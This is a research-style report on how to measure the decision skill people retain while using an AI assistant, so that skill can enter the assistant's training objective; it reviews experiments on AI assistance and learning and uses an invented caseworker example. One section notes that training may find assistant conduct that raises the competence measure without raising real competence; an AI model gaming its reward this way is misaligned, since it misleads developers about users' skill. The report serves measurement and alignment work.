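# Measuring the Decision Skill People Keep While Using an AI Assistant, for Use in the Assistant's Training Objective

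## What retained decision competence is and what an objective must observe

Retained decision competence is how well a person decides without an AI assistant after a period of working with one. An assistant can improve a person's work while their own skill fails to improve or declines, and nobody may notice until the assistant is unavailable or wrong and the person has to manage alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, call today's assistants short-term collaborators for this reason. They want developers to optimize what people can do without AI as well as what they can do with it.

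Training an assistant to preserve people's decision skill requires a way to score that skill, but a person's own skill can't be observed directly while the assistant does part of the work. Researchers have tried switching the assistant off and testing the person, estimating what the person would have decided without help, inferring skill from usage logs, and scoring a simulated person instead of the real one. These are all attempts to measure the same quantity, which needs a more exact definition than it usually gets.

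### Training on a reward

To train an assistant on a reward, a developer has the model answer many requests, gives each answer a numerical reward, and runs an algorithm that makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward may come from people who compare answers, from a second model trained to predict those people's choices, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs. If a user slowly forgets how to do the job but the reward stays the same, the forgetting has no effect on training.

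The obvious repair is to add the person's skill to the number. Write $\pi$ for the assistant's policy, meaning its way of responding to requests, $Q$ for the quality of the work that person and assistant produce together, and $C(\pi)$ for the competence people have after a period with that assistant. The assistance objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] + \lambda\, C(\pi)$$

where the first term is average assisted quality and $\lambda$ is a weight. If both terms are accuracies, $\lambda$ works as an exchange rate: at $\lambda = 0.5$ the developer would give up half a point of assisted accuracy to save one point of competence.

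Objectives roughly like this already exist. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a weighted sum of task quality and "durable capability gain", with deductions for risk, dependence and cost. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) choose a driving assistant's next action by a weighted sum of task reward and the "learnability" of the situations the driver will pass through. The most explicit version is in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, for which Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a coach for people learning to race drones. The coach's reward is the score the learner could expect from then on if the coach stopped helping, which the paper calls the Value of Independence.

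Neither of the two working systems computes $C$ during training. Wang and colleagues' reward is counterfactual, differs from what happens in training and is hard to estimate, so they train on the step-by-step change in a skill variable inside their simulator. They prove that this substitution is safe if unaided performance never falls as the skill variable rises, and if the better coach makes improvement at least as likely at every skill level. They can read the skill variable because they wrote the simulator, but a real person's skill can't be read directly. The measure Srivastava and colleagues use, learnability, is further from $C$. It is the estimated gap between what a student would score from a given situation with help and without it, which shows where there is room to improve but doesn't measure what the student can do.

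So training uses an estimate, the competence measure $M$, in place of $C$. If $e(\pi) = M(\pi) - C(\pi)$ is the error, the quantity that training actually raises is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] + \lambda\, M(\pi) = J(\pi) + \lambda\, e(\pi)$$

An error of the same size for every assistant does no harm, because it shifts all the totals equally, but an error that varies with the assistant's behavior can change their order.

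This report uses an invented example throughout to illustrate the sizes involved. A benefits caseworker decides whether households qualify for food assistance. She is right on 80% of cases alone and 92% with her AI assistant, which is right on 96% by itself. The setting is realistic. Government Executive (2026) described a tool, running on Anthropic's Claude chatbot, that answers policy questions from caseworkers in SNAP, the US food-assistance program, and Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes a wider move by states toward using AI in such programs.

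Suppose the developer can ship one of two assistants. The first gives finished answers, and after a year its users score 92% with it and 70% alone. The second asks for the caseworker's own view before giving one, and its users score 90% with it and 80% alone. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the totals are 1.27 and 1.30, so the second wins, as it does at any weight above 0.2. If $M$ overestimates the unaided score of the first assistant's users by ten points but is correct for the second's, the totals become 1.32 and 1.30, and training selects the assistant whose users score ten points lower alone. At this weight, the wrong assistant is selected whenever $M$ overestimates the first group's score by over six points more than the second's.

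### Why the 92% does not reveal the 80%

It would be convenient if assisted accuracy, which is cheap to collect, could stand in for competence. A little arithmetic rules that out. Suppose the caseworker takes the assistant's answer on a share $f$ of cases and decides the rest alone, and that the cases she hands over are neither easier nor harder than the others. Then

$$Q = 0.96 f + C(1 - f)$$

With $C = 0.80$ and $Q = 0.92$, she must be handing over 75% of her cases. But other pairs fit the same 92%.

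| Accuracy alone | Share of cases handed over | Accuracy with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 92% |
| 60% | 89% | 92% |
| 40% | 93% | 92% |
| 20% | 95% | 92% |

A caseworker whose own accuracy has halved can keep the same assisted score by relying on the assistant a bit more, which is sensible as her own judgment gets worse. If she hands over every decision, assisted accuracy rises to 96% and no longer depends on $C$. Training an assistant on $Q$ alone therefore creates some pressure toward full delegation, where $Q$ carries no information about $C$.

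Real caseworkers do not fit this model neatly. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions each about SNAP rules. Those who saw no suggestions got 49% right, while those who saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was 96–100% accurate got about 76%. On easy questions, which most of the unassisted group could answer, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds, so it led people away from answers they would probably have found alone. Answers given with the assistant on, whether right or wrong, are therefore poor evidence of a person's own skill. The 49% comes from people who never saw the chatbot, and nobody tested the others after taking it away, so the experiment measures how advice affects answers but not how much competence people retain.

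### Performance during practice and durable learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before AI assistants existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behavior observable during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer. Retention means keeping a skill over weeks, months and years (Pan and Bjork, 2020), and transfer means being able to use it in situations that differ from the training. Near transfer covers situations similar to the practised ones, and far transfer covers quite different ones.

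Performance during practice can understate or overstate learning. In an experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze daily for 17 days. One group found no food at the end until day 11, and until then made as many errors as rats that never got any. Once the food appeared, the group's errors fell at once to about the level of rats fed from the start, so the rats had learned the maze before their behavior showed it. In people, drilling one thing repeatedly usually improves results during the session, but spreading practice out usually gives better retention, as Baddeley and Longman found when they taught British postal workers to type the new postcodes. Learners tend to take a smooth session as proof of progress and may therefore choose the worse method.

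An assistant adds a second gap between performance and retained skill. In the maze or at the keyboard, learners produced the whole performance themselves. With an assistant, part of the output comes from the assistant, and even the skill the person shows may not last. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) predicted later unaided puzzle-solving from performance while help was available. The predictions were too high for people who had used the help and too low for those who had not, so the error varied with assistance, which makes it harmful.

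### Fixing the definition

The closest published definition belongs to Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, who compares what people can do without the tool before they start using it and again some time later, and who counts both how well the skill lasts and whether it carries over to new problems. That leaves some settings open, and the value of $C$ depends on them heavily. Written out,

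$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\, q(x) \mid \text{history with } \pi,\ \text{aids } T,\ \text{delay } d \,\right]$$

where $q(x)$ is the quality of the person's decision on case $x$, $D$ is the range of cases, $T$ the aids that remain, and $d$ the time since the assistant last helped.

The choice of test cases can change the measured score more than any plausible effect of an assistant. In a study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers who saw no suggestions scored 22% on the hard questions and 75% or more on the easy ones. The researchers sorted the questions by those same scores, which exaggerates the gap. The caseworkers also thought only about half the questions resembled their daily work. A developer who worries about how people will decide during an outage should sample the ordinary mix of cases, while one who wants people to catch the assistant's mistakes needs cases the assistant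 tends to get wrong, which may be rare.

"Unaided" should mean without the assistant or any substitute for it, such as another chatbot. People may still use other materials, such as notes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) argues that any claim about what AI use does to a person should state how long after the interaction it holds, since differences can fade, persist or grow. A test on the next working day fits an outage of the assistant, and a test a month later fits a withdrawn product. But people also get practice during a month of working alone, so the later score mixes what they kept with what they relearned.

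Fan splits cognitive work into functions such as planning, generation, monitoring, verification and correction. For the caseworker, deciding means noticing that a file raises a question, judging the answer, checking it and persisting until she has one. Many tests cover only the judging. A multiple-choice item gives her the question of whether a client may deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, but in the office she has to notice for herself that the client is over 60 or disabled and that the rule therefore applies. If the assistant has been doing the noticing for a year, a test that supplies the question will not detect the loss of her ability to notice it herself.

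For the caseworker, $D$ is the ordinary mix of files, each presented raw. She has the policy manual and a calculator but no language model. She is tested on the first working day after she last used the assistant. Her score of 80% is the share of files she decides correctly under these conditions.

$C$ is a level of skill, and it can be low for different reasons. *AI as Teammate* (2026) uses "de-skilling" to mean the atrophy of a skill the learner once had, through sustained disuse. A trainee who has used the assistant since her first day may score just as badly without having lost any skill. The objective treats both cases as low $C$, which seems right, since the household with the wrong decision is equally badly off either way. But the remedies differ, and a baseline test is needed to tell the two cases apart.

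### Two hard cases

A caseworker who is right on 80% of the files she finishes but abandons one in ten has a competence of 72% under the definition, because an abandoned file is undecided and somebody is waiting for it. One can argue for 80%, on the ground that persistence is motivation and she could finish if it mattered. Both numbers are still worth recording separately. Liu and colleagues gave participants a "skip" button and counted skipped problems apart from solved ones. In their reading experiment, people who had just lost the AI skipped more than people who never had it. However, these experiments had no penalty for wrong answers, and participants in the fraction experiments knew that their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved, so giving up had almost no consequences. Giving up at work usually does have consequences, so a test of persistence needs stakes similar to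 the job's.

The other case is a person who decides well only with a reference book. Without her manual, the caseworker might fall from 80% to 55%. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that worse performance after losing a useful resource is not by itself evidence that using it harmed anyone. The manual will still be available when the assistant is down, so it belongs among the permitted aids and her competence is 80%.

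The same reasoning applies to the assistant. If the caseworker's accuracy drops from 92% to 80% when the assistant is switched off, the twelve-point drop reflects the missing assistance and is not evidence that she has lost skill. To detect a change in her skill, we have to compare her with similar caseworkers who have a different history with the assistant and take the same test with the same aids. If they also score 80%, she has lost nothing relative to them. If they score 88%, the eight-point gap is plausibly an effect of her history.

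The definition uses unaided performance for practical reasons: the assistant can fail, its owner can change or withdraw it, and somebody has to be able to tell when it is wrong. These reasons don't require rejecting the view, held by some philosophers of mind, that external tools can be part of a person's thinking and that unaided performance therefore has no special standing. If an assistant were as dependable and as easy to check as a printed manual, the right response would be to make the weight $\lambda$ small, because a judgment about how much independence is worth belongs in the weight and is better kept out of the measurement.

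### Confidence, authority and reliance

Confidence is the easiest substitute to collect, but it is among the least trustworthy. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an experiment by Fernandes and others in which a language model improved people's logical reasoning, but people remained poor judges of their own performance. Asking the caseworker whether she could still manage alone measures her belief about $C$, and a year of smooth work with the assistant may well inflate that belief.

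Formal authority is also different from decision competence. She may sign every determination and have the right to overrule the assistant at any time. But as Fan notes of learners, a person can keep full decision authority and still delegate the thinking. A human signature shows who answers for the decision, which matters, but not that the signer could have reached it.

Reliance causes the most confusion because heavy use looks like lost competence. If a caseworker is right on 80% of cases alone and the assistant is right on 96%, following it is usually sensible. If she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, following it every time would beat the 92% she actually reaches with its help. Sensible reliance depends on knowing how good the assistant is and where it fails. The Los Angeles caseworkers mostly lacked this knowledge. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated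 with its real accuracy (0.04), and they reported following it about 70% of the time, with no significant difference by its quality. On hard questions, they answered only 65% correctly even when its suggestions were always correct. A measure that treated agreement with the assistant as lost competence would have counted their rejection of good advice as skill.

### What a measure needs before training can use it

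A definition that would satisfy a psychologist may still be useless to a training run, which makes heavier demands than a one-off study.

1. The measure must register small changes. A score on twenty cases from someone who is 80% accurate has a standard error of about nine points. To detect a fall from 80% to 77% reliably (80% power, 5% significance), one needs roughly 2,900 cases before and as many after. No caseworker can supply that, so the estimate has to pool many people. Fan reaches a similar view for students, planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations and samples in the thousands.

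2. It must come often enough. A reward normally attaches to an answer or a conversation. If the caseworker asks thirty questions a day and takes one test a month, some six hundred answers share a single score, and the algorithm has almost nothing to tell the good ones from the bad.

3. The change must be attributable to the assistant's conduct. Competence also moves with experience, staff turnover and new rules. What training needs is the history-level counterfactual, meaning what this person's competence would be today had they been assisted differently, or not at all. A before-and-after comparison does not give it, since people with another history would have changed too. The assistant can also contaminate the reading directly. When the drone coach that Wang and colleagues built works with real learners, it infers their skill from how fast they fly between gates, and during coaching it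 shares control of the drone, so some of that speed is presumably its own.

4. It must cost little. If the caseworker decides a live file alone, her expected accuracy on it falls by twelve points, so a hundred such tests mean about twelve extra wrong decisions unless someone corrects them. Practice files avoid that harm and take up working time instead: at the 38 seconds or so that the unassisted caseworkers in Los Angeles spent on a question, 45 questions take about half an hour. Someone also has to produce the right answers, and Gosciak and colleagues had two experts confirm each one.

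5. It must survive being optimized. Training searches for any conduct that raises $M$, including conduct that leaves $C$ where it was. A measure can track competence closely among today's users and stop tracking it once the assistant has changed in response to the measure. In the notation above, a validation study estimates $e(\pi)$ for the assistant people were using at the time, and training then moves to a different $\pi$.

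## Studies that take the assistant away

The most direct way to measure retained competence is to take the assistant away and score what people do alone. A researcher randomly assigns people to two groups, lets one group work or study with an assistant for a while, and then gives both groups the same test without it. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average scores estimates how using the assistant affected people's competence.

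An unaided score also reflects anything else that affects performance on the test, such as effort, irritation at losing the tool, memory of particular questions and cheating. These cancel out if they affect both groups equally, but if working with the assistant changes them, the change will look like a difference in competence.

### Three short experiments

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with paid online participants, in sessions of about 15 minutes. In the first, 354 people worked through fraction problems of rising difficulty. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same three final problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of them, and the control group solved 74%.

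The rule for choosing whom to analyze could account for that whole gap. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could meet the second requirement by copying the chatbot's answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the final problems, the averages would have been about 55% with AI and 54% without. Zero is an extreme assumption, but people who can't solve three of those 12 problems probably wouldn't score much higher.

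The researchers designed the second experiment to avoid this problem. They recruited 667 people, gave them three easy fraction problems to solve without help at the start, and used this pretest instead of the assisted problems to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of both groups, 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The controls also had a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest, which disappeared when the AI group lost the chatbot. The gap shrank to six points, with the AI group at 71% and the controls at 77%. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the figures were 78% and 85%.

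The third experiment used reading comprehension. After exclusions, 168 people read pairs of short texts and answered multiple-choice questions from SAT practice material. They answered the first five with or without GPT-5 and the last three alone. Those who had used GPT-5 answered 76% of the last three correctly, compared with 89% for the others. The estimates are imprecise, since the reported confidence intervals translate to a loss of between 1 and 12 percentage points in the second experiment and between 3 and 22 in the third.

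| Final three problems | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | Had AI before | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Never had AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second experiment | Had AI before | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Never had AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading | Had AI before | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Never had AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The last column is simply what remains after the other two.

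### Lost skill or lost persistence

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so part of each gap comes from people giving up. In the table, the AI groups skipped 9, 3 and 7 points more than the controls, against total gaps of 17, 6 and 13 points. (In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could easily be chance.) Even if the AI groups would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the loss, and wrong answers account for the rest.

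That other half may not be lost skill. A wrong answer had no consequences for participants in these experiments, so someone who resented losing the chatbot could type a careless answer as easily as press "skip". It is also more likely that the controls improved than that fifteen minutes with a chatbot made adults forget fractions. The controls had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by themselves and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. In both fraction experiments, the first test problem repeated one from the practice set, so the controls had already worked it out, while an AI user may only have copied its answer. The score therefore seems to reflect both practice that the AI group missed and some unwillingness to carry on.

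Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. They tested people immediately afterward, and nobody knows whether the feeling lasts until the next day.

The definition of $C$ already counts an abandoned file as a failure, so an objective should include both skill and persistence, with persistence measured at stakes similar to those on the job. If losing a very convenient assistant makes people reluctant to try on tests, that reluctance lowers $M$ for that assistant but not for a less convenient one, even though it might disappear at work. Researchers could check for this error by paying a random half of the participants for each correct answer. If the gap closes among the paid participants, it was mostly due to effort.

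The second experiment also provides weak evidence that asking the AI for answers harms later performance. Of those who had the AI, 61% said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%. But those who didn't use it had practiced much as the controls had, and the controls solved only 77%. Most of that 12-point difference must reflect existing differences between the people in the two groups, which a pretest of three easy fractions had not detected. The same kind of selection may explain some of the low scores of those who asked for answers.

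### Longer practice and later tests

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. According to Fan's figures, students who practiced with plain GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken alone. A third group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of students without AI, and the researchers detected no deficit in the exam, though they could have missed a small one.

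These results matter for the choice of $M$. Plain GPT-4 ranks above no AI on practice scores but below it on exam scores. The hint-giving tutor ranks above plain GPT-4 on practice scores, and the exam scores are consistent with that order. An assisted score can therefore rank two assistants correctly and still be wrong about whether either is better than no assistant.

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer before testing. He gave 120 Brazilian business students two weeks to prepare a short talk on a topic in AI, half of them with ChatGPT and half without any AI. Forty-five days later he gave a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions to the 85 who came back. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%.

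The long delay and the surprise are strengths, because nobody could cram. But the score reflects much besides retention. Each student prepared one topic from a set, but the test covered the whole set, so part of the score depended on material from other students' talks. Nobody checked whether the no-AI group had avoided AI. The ChatGPT group also reported less study time, 3.2 hours against 5.8 for the no-AI group. When Barcaui adjusts for study time, the gap falls from 11 points to 6.5. The adjustment compares the groups at about 4.5 hours, which few students in either group seem to have reported, so it depends heavily on the statistical model.

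One careful experiment found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing for up to 35 minutes and write an essay on it. Proctors watched the rooms. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students allowed to use AI for the task scored 6.7 points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, on new questions, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

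Assisted work can also understate how much people gain from using an AI. Students wrote only slightly better essays than the control group while they had the AI, and the difference could have been chance. A week later, when everyone wrote alone, graders rated the former AI users' essays clearly higher for style and relevance to the question. A measure based on the assisted essays would have missed most of this benefit.

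Contractor and Reyes also sorted AI users by their chat logs. Those who had the AI write for them produced much better essays at first, but this advantage was gone a week later. Those who used it for explanations kept a gain in test scores of 0.29 standard deviations, against 0.19 for the first group. The two gains are close and neither is statistically reliable, so the test scores don't show that one way of using AI taught people more than the other.

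In the longest of these experiments, Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani trained more than 200 chess club members for 12 weeks on a purpose-built app. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's description of the platform, explains that every student received automatic alerts when a position contained an important opportunity, and one group also had a button that revealed the best move. Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students with the button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%. Requests for help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, even though the students knew they were relying on it too much.

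The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, that alone would bring 64% down to about 49%, and the rest of the shortfall would have to come from learning less per game. Poulidis traces the loss to requests for help on positions that were hard for the student but within reach. Help on trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. Since everyone received AI alerts, the experiment compares two ways of giving help and does not show whether either group would have done better with no AI.

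### How large the effects are, and when they appear

| Study | When the unaided test took place | Difference from the no-AI group | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | At once | −6 points | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | At once | −13 points | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | Later exam | −17% of the control score | −0.19 |
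| Contractor and Reyes | At once | +6.7 points | +0.27 |
| Contractor and Reyes | One week | +5.1 points | +0.27 |
| Barcaui | 45 days | −11 points | −0.68 |

Studies usually report effects in standard deviations, dividing the difference between groups by the spread of people's scores. This makes different tests comparable for some purposes but hides the effect in points. Barcaui's ChatGPT group scored 16% below his control group in relative terms, almost the same as the 17% drop in the Turkish exam. But the first effect is 0.68 standard deviations and the second is 0.19, because the school students' marks varied much more relative to their average. Contractor and Reyes report 0.27 for both of their tests, although the gain in points shrank by a quarter between them. The objective in the first section adds assisted accuracy to unaided accuracy, so it needs effects in points on a stated range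 of cases.

The differences range from about 5 to 13 points, excluding the first fractions experiment. In the caseworker example, $M$ overestimated one group by just over six points more than the other, and that was enough to select the wrong assistant. A careless unaided test can easily have errors that large.

Cheating is one such error. Contractor and Reyes recorded rule-breaking by about 5% of the control group on the first test, even with proctors present, and the rate was about 12.6 percentage points higher among students who had been allowed AI. They estimate that rule-breaking accounts for at most a third of the immediate gain. The problem could be far worse without supervision. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analyzed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, covering 3.2 million learning interactions. According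 to Fan's summary, scores on supervised retention tests fell after ChatGPT appeared while unsupervised scores rose, so the unsupervised tests alone would have suggested that students were retaining more.

The delay before the test matters too, but it doesn't determine whether people who used AI do better or worse. Studies have found losses immediately and after 45 days, and gains immediately and after a week. Contractor and Reyes cite two further experiments in which people who had learned with AI also did better, one on writing cover letters after a day and the other on modifying code after a week. A delayed test protects against temporary effects. By the next day, annoyance at losing the chatbot has probably faded, and so has the memory of an answer seen five minutes earlier. We defined the caseworker's competence as of the next working day, so a test in the minute after the assistant disappears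 is too early.

Evidence on transfer is thinner. The fraction problems were identical or close to the practice set. Contractor and Reyes used new questions and a new essay prompt, but on the same topic, which is near transfer. Fan describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to knowledge or transfer. We can't tell from these results how someone would handle a quite different kind of case, such as a benefits file governed by a rule that changed last week.

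### Why the studies disagree in sign

The best-supported explanation is that results depend on who does the practice. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments. The average was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses tended to occur where the AI could do the exercise for the learner, and gains where it coached the learner. In one trial that Fan describes, 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI assessed their attempts, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The Turkish trial is the cleanest comparison because it randomly assigned students to get either answers or hints from the same model. But as Fan points out, the researchers randomized the interface and didn't control how much thinking each student did, so the explanation is a strong candidate but not established.

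Study time is a second explanation, which Contractor and Reyes raise themselves. Their students spent about 33 minutes learning on average, with or without AI, but those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Barcaui's students could stop when they liked, and the ones with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. People may learn more per minute with an assistant and still end up knowing less if they use it to finish early. Most people at work are in the same position as Barcaui's students. A caseworker whose assistant halves the time per file will probably be given more files rather than time to study.

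The tests also measured different things. A student may be able to answer questions about gene editing after reading a chatbot's explanation, but people mostly learn to add fractions or find a chess move by practicing. The caseworker needs both explanation and practice, because she has to know the rules and recognize which one applies to a file.

Averages also hide differences between people. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week physics experiments with 387 students. When students had to use the system, weak students gained from its AI-generated hints, while the strongest gained nothing and became worse at regulating their own study. When students could choose when to ask for AI feedback, the strongest gained too. At Middlebury, the students with the lowest grades and admission scores gained almost nothing. An assistant could therefore raise average competence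 without helping some of its users, and the objective as written would not detect this.

### Failing to learn and losing a skill

Almost everyone in these experiments was learning something. Fan distinguishes people who use AI to apply a skill they already have from people who are still developing the skill, and notes that the same person can be in either group depending on the task. For example, the software engineers Shen and Tamkin studied were professionals, but the programming library they were tested on was new to them. People lose a skill, rather than fail to learn it, when they fall below their own earlier level.

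By that standard, the chess study found no loss, since both groups improved. Barcaui describes the ChatGPT group in his study as forgetting faster, but he gave no test right after the study period, and his forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100%. The 11-point gap could equally mean that the ChatGPT group learned less in the first place.

To show a loss of skill, researchers need to give people the same test before they start using the assistant and after a long period of use, and compare them with a similar group that goes without it. The second fractions experiment had a pretest and a control group, but people used the AI for only minutes, and the final problems were different from the pretest problems and mostly harder. For working professionals, the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from less controlled designs. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of customer-support agents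 in which AI helped workers learn, and another of endoscopists that suggests the reverse.

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious growths on their screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is an observational study of endoscopists at several centers. Contractor and Reyes describe its findings as consistent with deskilling, and Liu and colleagues class the evidence as correlational. Their caution is warranted because, when researchers don't assign exposure to AI at random, a change in the patients, the workload or the staff can look like a change in skill.

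Colonoscopy studies have the added difficulty that nobody knows how many growths the patients have. A common score is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth. If that share falls, the doctor may be missing more growths, or the patients may have fewer. It is again unclear whether a decline in performance would last. A doctor used to on-screen prompts might look less carefully on days without them and recover after a week. That would matter to that week's patients but would call for a different remedy from lost skill.

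A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the software for several months, and have all of them read the same recorded examinations unaided before and after. Recordings keep the patients constant but don't test how well endoscopists steer the camera. Caseworkers would be easier to study this way, because two groups can decide the same files from start to finish.

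## Unaided tests during continuing use

The experiments described so far ended after one round of testing without the assistant. A developer who trains an assistant on its users' competence needs repeated scores while people continue to use it. One source is the unaided probe, in which the person periodically decides a case without the assistant and someone scores the decision.

Airports have run a similar system for years. Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that a security screener's ordinary work hardly shows whether she could find one. Many X-ray machines therefore project a prerecorded image of a weapon into a small share of the bags, usually 1–4% according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The screener presses a button when she suspects a threat, and the screen immediately shows whether it was a projected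 one. Her score is the hit rate, the share of projected threats she finds. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many European airports, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

Buser and colleagues studied screeners whose machines had no automatic explosive detection, so there was no automated help to take away. The screeners' scores show how well probes can measure a skill during a working day. For the caseworker, a probe also requires switching off her assistant.

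### Choosing, timing and scoring the probes

The caseworker's competence covers the ordinary mix of files, so the files for her unaided tests should be drawn at random from that mix. She has to receive each file in its raw form, because a ready-made question would reveal what she needs to notice herself.

A computer should also schedule the probes at random, so that neither she nor her supervisor can save them for quiet afternoons. If every eligible file has the same chance of selection, she can't tell from a probe this morning whether another will follow. Our definition puts the test on the first working day after she last used the assistant, so the draw should cover files at the start of a shift, before she has opened the assistant. If she may postpone or decline a probe, the system must record when she does, since people will probably decline the hard ones.

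Scoring the tests requires an answer key, and closed files that two reviewers have decided independently are a better source for it than the assistant's answers. The assistant is wrong on 4% of cases, so scoring caseworkers by their agreement with it would give them credit for any mistakes they had picked up from it.

The key should also contain both kinds of answer. A screener who raises the alarm at every bag has a perfect hit rate. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that screeners of cabin baggage raised the alarm on anywhere from 0% to 19% of bags with no projected threat, so their hit rates partly reflected how readily they pressed the button. A standard remedy is the sensitivity index

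$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one caseworker turns away 90% of ineligible households and 20% of eligible ones, while another turns away 80% and 5%. The first has the higher hit rate, but her $d'$ is 2.1 and her colleague's is 2.5. Probes made up only of ineligible households would rank them the wrong way round.

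A wrong decision on a live file can cost a household its food money. Airport tests avoid the equivalent danger because the threat is a fictional image and the screener must inspect the bag again once the image has gone. Testing the caseworker on closed or invented files also avoids the danger. Live files can be used too if her decisions are checked afterwards. Suppose she decides alone, the system compares her decision with the assistant's, and a colleague who is always right settles any disagreement. If her mistakes and the assistant's are unrelated, they disagree on about 22% of yes-or-no decisions, and only the 0.8% that both get wrong go uncorrected. If the assistant makes mistakes only on files that she also gets wrong, 4% go uncorrected. Both figures are below the 8% she gets wrong in ordinary assisted work, so the main drawback is the time the colleague spends settling disagreements.

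### How well projected threats measure skill

Buser and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million projected threats from 728 screeners over four years. To check whether hit rates on these threats reflected real detection, they compared them with results from about 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners with higher hit rates did better in the covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher went with almost 1.5 times the odds of passing, enough to raise the average pass rate of 79% to about 85%. Hit rates on projected threats were above 79%, so the fictional items were probably easier to detect than the real ones. A 90% hit rate therefore doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons, but it still helps distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones.

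One reason for the difference may be that many projections look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images and found that 34% contained a visible artifact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners could learn to look for the artifacts, which would raise their scores without improving security. Invented benefits files carry the same risk if they are tidier than real households' paperwork, which is a reason to prefer closed files with the names changed.

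The difficulty of the probes matters at least as much as their realism. Hofer and Schwaninger compared hit rates on odd and even days for 333 screeners of cabin baggage. With seven months of data, the correlation was only 0.33, probably because nearly all the screeners found almost every threat. For 74 screeners of hold baggage, who saw harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The hold-baggage system also showed each threat in a fixed position in a fixed bag, which removed some random variation. If caseworkers get 97% of their probes right, the files are too easy to show whose skill is declining.

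### Switching off help in stages

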